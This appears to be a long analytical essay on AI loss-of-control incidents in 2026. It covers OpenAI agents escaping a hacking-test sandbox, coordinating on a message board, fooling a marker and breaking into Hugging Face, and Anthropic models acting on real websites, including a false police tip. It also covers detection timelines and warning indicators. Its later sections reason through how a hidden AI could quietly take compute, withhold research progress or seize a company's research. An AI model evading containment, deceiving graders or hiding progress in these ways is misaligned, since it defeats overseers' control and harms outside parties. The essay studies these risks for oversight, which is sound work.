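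Critics have attacked the essay on other grounds. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. They probably do, but that has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

A better objection is that slow institutions may not refuse an AI that behaves well. They are good at rejecting things that look unreliable or break the rules, but Yampolskiy's patient AI would seem reliable and appear to follow the rules. Slow adoption would then make the window longer. It would also give people more time to discover the AI's aims, but that would help only if they had some way to look for them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a strong case against a takeover within weeks, but a much weaker one against an AI that gains power with everybody's permission.

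### The 2026 incidents as failures of containment

Security specialists were often less impressed by the July attack than the many people who took it as proof that an AI could turn on its makers. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He called the security of the test environments extremely lax and said the agents communicated with each other because they had been rewarded for it. Although he sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne saw negligence and no sign of a super-capable AI going rogue. MINT Research quotes Dan Guido, founder of the security company Trail of Bits, calling the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

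Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that very basic engineering would have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of rogue machines suits OpenAI because it makes the company seem less to blame and its products seem more powerful.

Several details support this reading. Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that researchers described the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy their own weights out, so the models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* adds that about 95% of the agents involved came from a single internal model, which might simply have been a bad one.

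Anthropic's incidents can look even more innocent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, in one case Claude was told that it had no internet access and was given no limits on which systems it could enter, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The institute still counts this as a sign of lost control, because Claude carried on after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

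If the sceptics are right, the agents wanted only to finish a test and had no reason to prepare secretly for anything larger. The evidence mostly supports this. But describing their actions as "exactly what they were trained to do" is incomplete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* adds that, by OpenAI's account, the model understood its limits and worked around them. Training may have rewarded success so heavily that breaking the rules became a good way to succeed. In that case Misra is right about the cause, but the model still ignores restrictions that get in its way.

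OpenAI has a reason to exaggerate. Thickstun told ABC News that the disclosure suited a company that needed to raise money, because investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". But Astral Codex Ten notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused training after the attack, which would have been an expensive way to get publicity. Some evidence also comes from outside OpenAI, since Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

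The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems will produce sooner or later, even with careful operators. It implies that such accidents will happen again, though it sounds reassuring. They have already happened in more than one place, so a single badly built sandbox can't explain them all. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also writes about AI risk, picks out two examples from METR's list of 44 cases. An OpenAI model crashed the server for its task and then tried to hack METR's own systems, and an Anthropic model got out of a restricted environment and onto the internet.

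Astral Codex Ten quotes a Reuters report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that an agent left notes inside OpenAI's systems with instructions for getting free of the company's internal constraints. The notes were apparently for future versions of the agent, and their purpose may only have been to help those versions do better on tests. But the notes could have outlasted the task, so a short-term aim can still have long-term effects.

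Kapoor and Narayanan find some comfort in the fact that the public learned about the agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They see this as support for their "continuity hypothesis", the idea that AI's abilities and dangers grow gradually enough for people to see trouble coming. Alexander rejects a cruder version of this reasoning, in which a mild first incident shows that later ones will be mild. He writes that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain, and that nobody should conclude from this that the hurricane is harmless.

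Known incidents can also mislead because people hear mostly about the agents that failed to hide. Suppose ten clumsy agents and ten careful ones misbehave, and people catch 90% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the careful ones. On average, they will know of nine clumsy agents and one careful one, and will probably conclude that agents are clumsy. Nothing suggests that there were ten careful agents in 2026, but the list of caught agents would look much the same if there had been.

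The sceptics recommend better containment, which would help against both kinds and which their opponents can accept. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They are less sure about the future because controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and they expect companies to keep up only if those companies invest enough in control.

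## How soon people notice, and how soon they understand

The agents that broke into Hugging Face gave themselves away several times, as the sceptics expect a misbehaving AI to do, but OpenAI still took weeks to stop them. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident gives enough dates to measure the time from the agents' first unsanctioned steps to the first response that worked.

### From the first message to the first stop

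OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent needed a file it couldn't get, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note asking for it on a shared internal server. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 0 |
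| About 26 May | An internal team sees some of the messages and some forbidden internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents, but they advise that the run need not stop | 46 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has administrator control of the server | 54 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 56 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60–62 |
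| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 65 |
| 19 July | After a new alert, staff begin stopping the runs | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the break-in | 69 |

The window lasted 68 days, from the first message to the first stops. After 14 days, somebody at OpenAI noticed agents doing things they shouldn't, and the first stops came 54 days later. The first alert came 22 days before those stops. The window could also be counted from 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to get round its internet block, which would make it 72 days.

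If the agents had been multiplying on their own, the second part of the delay would have allowed far more growth than the first. An AI that doubled its resources every ten days would have about 2.6 times its original resources after 14 days, and 42 times that amount after another 54 days.

On 27 June, responders traced unusual network activity to AI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. But the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, perhaps because some hacking looks normal in a hacking test. As this case shows, people can know that AI agents are behind unusual activity without knowing that it matters.

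A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. Staff investigated, found the takeover, replaced the server, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. The repair was good, but the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know at this point about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen the board about 40 days earlier, and the June responders had also seen it. The company concedes that behaviour like this doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. That may help explain why the people who had seen the board and the people who could have stopped the tests never worked out together what was happening.

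The last step, finding out whose intruder had broken into Hugging Face, took evidence from both companies. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. The alert two days later seemed unrelated. Then OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had begun stopping the runs the day before, so in this case it responded slightly before the companies fully recognized what had happened.

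Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring, and indeed no alarm went off at OpenAI while its agents were attacking another company. But OpenAI had three earlier chances to prevent the attack, which began 46 days after the first sighting, 14 days after the first alert and six days after staff discovered the takeover of the server. Stopping the tests at any of those points, and keeping them stopped, would probably have been enough.

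Once the attack was under way, people had much less time. The agents took under 13 hours to go from their first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring, and created a new administrator account.

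OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag worrying behaviour. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The rule about pausing may matter more, because in June people received an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the company has spent weeks studying the incident, but it is harder to know how well the monitoring would detect behaviour that nobody has studied yet.

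### What outside investigators could and couldn't check

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages.

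The attack also faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. This helped limit the damage, but the investigators don't know why it happened. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

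The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, though they say the text notes every important removal. An OpenAI model did most of the reading for them, about 1,300 very long transcripts. It made mistakes, and some went unnoticed for a while.

OpenAI also chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include how the company had detected and investigated the incident, so OpenAI is the only source for the sighting in May and the advice in June. Neither makes the company look good, which is a reason to believe them. But if staff saw something before 26 May and OpenAI doesn't know or hasn't said so, people had more than 54 days to act.

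Even after OpenAI had identified its agents, their motive was hard to establish. The company and the outside investigators published their findings on the same day, 37 days after the link to Hugging Face, but they describe the motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic marker worked so that they could fool it. In their account, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves within hours of meeting on the message board, but believed the marker would read their records and fail them for cheating.

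The disagreement is partly about emphasis. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the marker and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. But the check that the agents feared didn't exist, and they could have handed in their answers and received full marks. To predict the agents' next move in July, OpenAI's staff would have had to guess both what the agents wanted and what they wrongly believed about their own exam.

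### Whether a real window would be longer

Cotra reads the incident as more than halfway to a takeover, but it is a flawed measure of how long a hostile AI could go unrecognised, because some of its flaws would make the estimate too long and others too short.

Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents planned to hide from humans, though the agents worked hard to fool the automatic marker and often looked for ways round automated security checks. In one of the clearest attempts to deceive people, an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change it proposed to Hugging Face's code. The agents also wrote out their intentions in plain language as they worked. An AI like Sable, which takes care never to attract attention, would surely have gone unnoticed for more than two weeks.

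It might not have had the next 54 days, though. The July agents looked like overeager exam candidates, and people readily continued the tests. Evidence that an AI had deliberately hidden from its developers would be much more alarming. Careful deception could therefore delay the point at which people notice but help them understand sooner after that, if they find the evidence at all.

On the other hand, OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards. They ran without the hacking filters, and they had neither the detailed instructions that OpenAI's products use nor the second model that checks risky actions in those products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The test also gave agents an unusual reason to cheat, because 198 of its 898 tasks have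 never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

For these reasons, the incident is a poor guide to how people would discover a chatbot's misbehaviour. It is more useful for judging the danger inside an AI company, because the strongest models run first in research systems, with the fewest restrictions. OpenAI admits that it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning mainly on agents that help staff write code, and less on research.

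Later discoveries suggest that the 68 days cover only the activity that people found first. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, independent researchers published evidence on 4 September that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June, and had used it to share answers and ways to escape their sandboxes. This disclosure came at least 96 days after the first edit. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. It said those agents had carried out only "benign tasks". OpenAI's August chronology includes neither event.

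### Anthropic's incidents and the false police tip

Anthropic's own cases were much smaller but took longer to find. SecurityWeek reports that the January break-in, which became known only in August, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts.

Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure, in July, hadn't detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop. Three is a tiny sample, but it suggests that Hugging Face, which shut the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its machines, was more alert than most victims.

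Claude sometimes understood the situation before any person did. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its targets were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that its targets were real but convinced itself otherwise, partly because it took the 2026 system date as proof of a simulation. An unreleased model stopped. Someone reading the models' reasoning as they worked might have spotted the problem within minutes.

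In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes more cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

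Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved killings and sent in a false tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticise the company for taking two months to report it.

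The tip did little harm, but it was almost impossible for the Philadelphia police to recognise it for what it was, because it came through a website that invites messages from strangers. Hugging Face, by contrast, could see that a stranger was running commands on its machines. An AI that worked through emails, online forms and freelance jobs, as Sable-mini does in the story, would give the people it dealt with very little to notice. Discovery would then depend on whoever held the AI's records, and if the AI were a stolen copy, there might be nobody holding them.

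Searching those records takes so much work that companies have to trust AI to do most of it. In Anthropic's largest scan, only about one transcript in 120 million contained a serious break-in. One person working full time would have needed about 77 years to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at a minute each.

How often models misbehave also varies greatly with the kind of work. According to 80,000 Hours, Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in its own hacking tests, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). That figure comes from one laboratory, and the tests encourage attacks. Nobody outside the companies knows the rate for models that staff use internally. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic how often in the past year such a model had acted outside its authorised environment, and complained in a second letter that the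 company hadn't answered.

Some of this behaviour can be detected faster. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. When it works, a model has almost no time to escape. It might not have caught the police tip, because Claude was supposed to be using websites, where filling in a form is normal.

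### How long human intruders stay hidden

Security firms have far more experience with human intruders, and they measure dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports figures from Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins, based on more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In 52% of cases the victim found the first evidence of the intruder, and in the rest someone outside told them.

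That median covers intruders with very different aims. Many criminals want money quickly, and a gang that locks a company's files for ransom has to reveal itself to collect. Spies want to stay in the network, and the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get remote technology jobs under false identities. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to intruders who hide for longer, often in network-edge equipment that lacks standard monitoring.

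An AI building an advantage would be more like the spies, and one inside a company would be somewhat like the false employees, who keep their access by doing the job. More time unnoticed would allow much more growth. Ten copies that doubled every ten days would become about 26 in 14 days and about 47,000 in 122 days, if they could find machines to run on. If they doubled every 30 days, they would reach only about 170 in 122 days.

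Some intrusions last much longer. Kutscher cites BRICKSTORM, a program that intruders install on network equipment to keep a secret way in. It can survive restarts and ordinary clean-ups, and in some cases stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can't tell how it got in or what it did for most of its stay. OpenAI's agents first wrote an unexpected file to the shared server on 20 April, exactly 90 days before the alert on 19 July, so a company with the usual 90-day limit would have been about to lose its earliest evidence.

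Mandiant can count only intruders that somebody found, so the true times must be longer. Suppose 100 intruders break in and investigators eventually find 60, with a median dwell time of 14 days. Because the other 40 are still hidden, the median for all 100 is at least the time it takes to find the fiftieth. That is about 36 days if the number still to be found among the 60 halves every 14 days. If investigators found only 45, there would be no median to report, because most of the intruders would still be inside.

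Dwell time also leaves out most of what went wrong at OpenAI. A bank that finds a stranger in its computers knows immediately that the stranger shouldn't be there. OpenAI's agents had a legitimate reason to be on its systems, so the staff who saw them had to decide whether their behaviour was a problem or just an untidy way of working. By Mandiant's measure, the agents' dwell time was about 14 days, the same as the median for human intruders. The data on human intruders has no equivalent of the 54 days that followed.

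### Proposed warning signs

If people are slow to understand what they see, it might help to agree in advance on what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI:

- *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate
- *manipulation* of users or operators
- *deception*, or causing people to believe false things
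- *self-preserving behaviour*, such as avoiding shutdown
- *unauthorised resource acquisition*, such as taking permissions or computing power
- *goal misgeneralisation*, or skilfully pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- *model and behaviour drift*, a gradual loss of good behaviour over time

The institute says researchers have already seen all seven signs, so a single sighting isn't enough to raise an alarm. Its warning levels depend on how often the signs appear and how many appear together. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across several products in use. Level 4 includes three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, people's attempts to correct the AI no longer work.

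The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on the scale. On 26 May, the forbidden internet access would have counted as unauthorised resource acquisition in a test, which is Level 1, the lowest level above normal. By mid-July the agents were still in a test, but they were doing real damage to another company. They had taken resources and misunderstood their goal. If fooling an automatic marker also counts as deception, the case had three indicators, which points to Level 4. The scale could have prompted the right conversation in June, but it leaves so much room for argument that it might not have settled the question.

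Several of the indicators, such as scheming and deception, also require people to know what the AI was trying to do, which is the difficult part. But anyone with access to the logs can see that an agent has permissions it shouldn't have. The signs that people can see early are therefore mostly the ones with innocent explanations.

*Signals in the Noise*, a June 2026 study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, included interviews with 14 experts and rated 12 traces that an AI might leave by how feasible it would be to look for them and how much they would reveal. Only two scored high on both. One is conversations, posted publicly by users, in which an AI pursues its own goals or tries to manipulate the user. The other is work that is far too thorough or sophisticated for its purpose. The July agents are an example of the second, since they carried out an attack as sophisticated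 as one by a professional hacking team to pass an exam.

The most important trace of rogue replication would be an AI making unexpected connections or copying itself across outside computers. The researchers rated this trace highly valuable but hard for outsiders to find, unless regulators could demand access to private data. They were more hopeful about monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of them every time it reasons. An agent running an open-weight model on its own machine wouldn't need to contact them.

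The study concludes that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with much confidence, and the German wiki case supports this. The 17,000 edits were on a public website, but independent researchers found them only after the attack on Hugging Face had made people look. The researchers also warn that the chance to detect such activity from outside "may be closing" as more AI runs on private machines. Operators add to the problem because, once an agent proves useful, they check its work less carefully and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over.

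EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tried to work out how much warning people would get if they gradually lost control of AI. Its model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into cooperative work, which helps people oversee the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work, which makes that oversight harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. Some cooperative work also produces uncooperative systems by accident, which the researchers call leakage, and people find and fix some of the bad behaviour. The outcome depends on whether they can fix it as fast as it arises.

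With the researchers' central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% of AI labour, well above the 10% that they somewhat arbitrarily treat as high risk. Halving the leakage, or making detection and repair three to six times as effective, would bring it just below 10%. The model measures time from the point when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. In the fastest failures, the uncooperative share passes 20% about five months later, when AI contributes twice as much as people. In the median failure, it passes 20% after about 1.4 years, when AI contributes ten times as much. Both times assume that AI labour doubles about every five months. OpenAI's 68 days would be almost half of the shorter period.

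These numbers depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check. The model counts all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself in later systems, which the researchers admit isn't true today, and it holds the rate of leakage constant. They don't claim to have built a working warning system. Their findings about observed misbehaviour are more useful. In the model, it usually rises with the real amount, even when uncooperative AIs undermine the monitoring. But every safe path has a dangerous one that looks almost the same, so a reassuring trend can't prove that things are going well. Many dangerous paths look like no safe one, so an alarming trend is better evidence than a reassuring one.

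EleutherAI recommends testing old models again with new methods, to learn how much the original tests missed. OpenAI did something similar after its agents broke into another company, when it reviewed the training of the models involved. In one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. The more serious kinds of unsanctioned communication between agents, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI could have measured both trends during training, but it didn't do so until after the attack.

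## How fast a hidden technological lead could grow

OpenAI took 68 days to stop its agents, and spies who break into company networks typically go undetected for 122 days. What an AI could achieve in that time depends on the technology it is developing, because some kinds of progress need only computers and others need laboratories or factories.

An AI could improve AI using only computers, but it would need a lot of them, because the surest way to test a training method is to train a model with it. Getting better at hacking takes fewer computers, because an AI can practise on its own copies of common programs. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that in April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand weaknesses in networks that people believed to be highly secure. People knew about this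 lead only because Anthropic told them. A lead in hacking also shrinks whenever somebody else finds and fixes a weakness the AI had found.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because people can advance these fields by reasoning and simulation. They expect drug development to speed up less, because it needs slow or expensive experiments. An AI could do some biology on its chips, but it would need a laboratory to check the results, which is why Sable, the fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spends months looking for a way into one. New weapons would also need factories. A secret lead would therefore probably begin in software.

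### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers.

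According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this estimate mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9, which would mean Anthropic now makes a year's progress at its earlier pace in about four months. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

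METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far results on tasks with clear answers apply to messier work.

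Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR accepts that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. So a company's models can be well ahead of those the public can see, even if no AI is hiding anything.

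OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. But hours are a poor measure of results, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will slow down the rest.

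OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) says that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time at complex coding for the systems that run finished models. The September report adds that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed, help that an AI working in secret would have to manage without.

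Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. Projections from test scores suggested that by September the best models could do tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents managed in real work, which would be about 12 minutes.

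This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat test results as a measure of real work. However, 80% is a strict standard for a researcher who can throw away a bad result and try again, so agents that fall far short of it may still speed up research a lot. It is a fairer standard for a hidden AI, which has few chips to waste and which each failure may expose. Naam also has very little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. The tests are also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

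### From faster research to dates

For AI to double overall progress, it would have to multiply the work of researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why using *effective compute*. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this measure as how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using an older model's algorithms.

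Better algorithms and more computing power both add to effective compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, two in total. If total progress doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two matter equally and the rate of discovery is proportional to

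√(labour × computing power for experiments).

Tripling the rate without extra chips therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then settles on about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI multiplies their work by about 12. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra had not seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

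The same formula suggests that a hidden AI with 1% of the company's chips for experiments would make discoveries at only a tenth of the company's rate, even if it could do as much work as the entire research staff. To keep up, it would need to do 100 times as much work as the staff, and it would also need chips to run its copies.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, use METR's estimate to forecast dates. They calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts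 at virtually every task before 2028.

One method extrapolates from the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates from what staff say about how much AI helps them, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures in which AI has already sped up progress by 1.7 times.

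But those futures were very unlikely in their model. Even in Daniel Kokotajlo's version, which had the fastest progress, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later they changed them a great deal, and the METR report was the biggest single reason. Agreement between several methods is less reassuring when they depend on the same estimate, especially if the best evidence for that estimate is secret.

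MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that industry is likely to expand explosively too. They write that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than the amount done by humans. Once AI does as much research as people, the combined effort should therefore start growing much faster.

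By one estimate, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.5 times a year, better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, and improvements made after the main training add another factor of three. Together, these increase effective computing power more than 30 times a year. The figure for improvements after training is an informal estimate from Anthropic, and the growth in computing power since 2022 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. A hidden AI also couldn't count on all of this growth, because the extra computing power comes from companies buying chips. Without that, growth would fall to about nine times a year.

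### What an AI could do with 1% of the chips

An AI inside a company might quietly use a small share of its developer's computing power. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If that factor is r, an AI using 1% of the company's computing power could match what the full amount achieves today after

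ln(100) / ln(r) years.

That is about 4.2 years if r is 3, and about 1.1 years if r is 60. The calculation assumes that the AI can use every new algorithm and trains its model for as long as the company would.

The missing 1% would be easy to overlook, though somebody might notice it. In August, OpenAI moved its most capable model, Astra, to more secure systems. Within a week, the computing power used to train and experiment with models of that class fell by 59.2%, and researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. The company called the total "largely unchanged", but its percentages imply a fall of about 2%, twice as much as the hidden AI would take. OpenAI's internal accounts are presumably more exact, but chips are reassigned so quickly that a missing 1% could have many innocent explanations.

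However, an AI that took four years to match today's best model would not have a lead. The company would have the same new algorithms and 100 times the computing power, so its models would be far ahead. If the AI kept its original number of chips while the company's computing power grew 4.5-fold each year, the company would by then have about 55,000 times as much computing power as the AI.

The AI could do better by running an existing model instead of training its own. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. An AI that could access the company's newest model could therefore use its 1% to run unmonitored copies. It would then match its developer but still not be ahead.

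An AI could get ahead by withholding discoveries. Sable does this with its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but an AI that wanted a lead would hide better ways to train AI. Suppose that agents doing the company's research make training nine times as efficient in a year but hand over only enough to make it three times as efficient. They have withheld half of the progress, in the sense that the company would need another threefold improvement to catch up. If they did this every year, their hidden models could eventually match the company's with 1% of the chips.

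| How much less computing power a given ability needs each year | Time for 1% to match what the full amount achieves today | Time for 1% to draw level with the company if agents withhold half the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times less | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times less | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60 times less | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

After that the AI would be ahead. The last column assumes that the AI keeps 1% of the company's chips as the company buys more. It also assumes that agents make all the discoveries and that no human independently finds the withheld half, which seems unlikely over eight years but more plausible over two.

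The company might not notice that its research was going more slowly than it should. If AI doubled the rate of progress but withheld half of that progress, the company would continue at its old rate, and its managers might decide that AI was less useful than they had hoped. Even with eleven weeks and a lot of private data, METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were 1.3x or 3x. Given that uncertainty, a company could easily fail to notice that half its progress was missing. It would be more likely to worry if its competitors began to overtake it.

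An AI could get ahead much sooner by taking control of the company's research, as Cotra's swarm and Agent-4 do. It would then have most of the company's chips instead of a secret 1%, and the speeds METR measured would apply almost in full. Its lead over the rest of the world would start as the company's lead over its competitors. That might be far too small for a decisive strategic advantage, but it could grow with each new model.

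### Secret leads in the past

People have kept important technology secret before, and their rivals usually caught up within a few years. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

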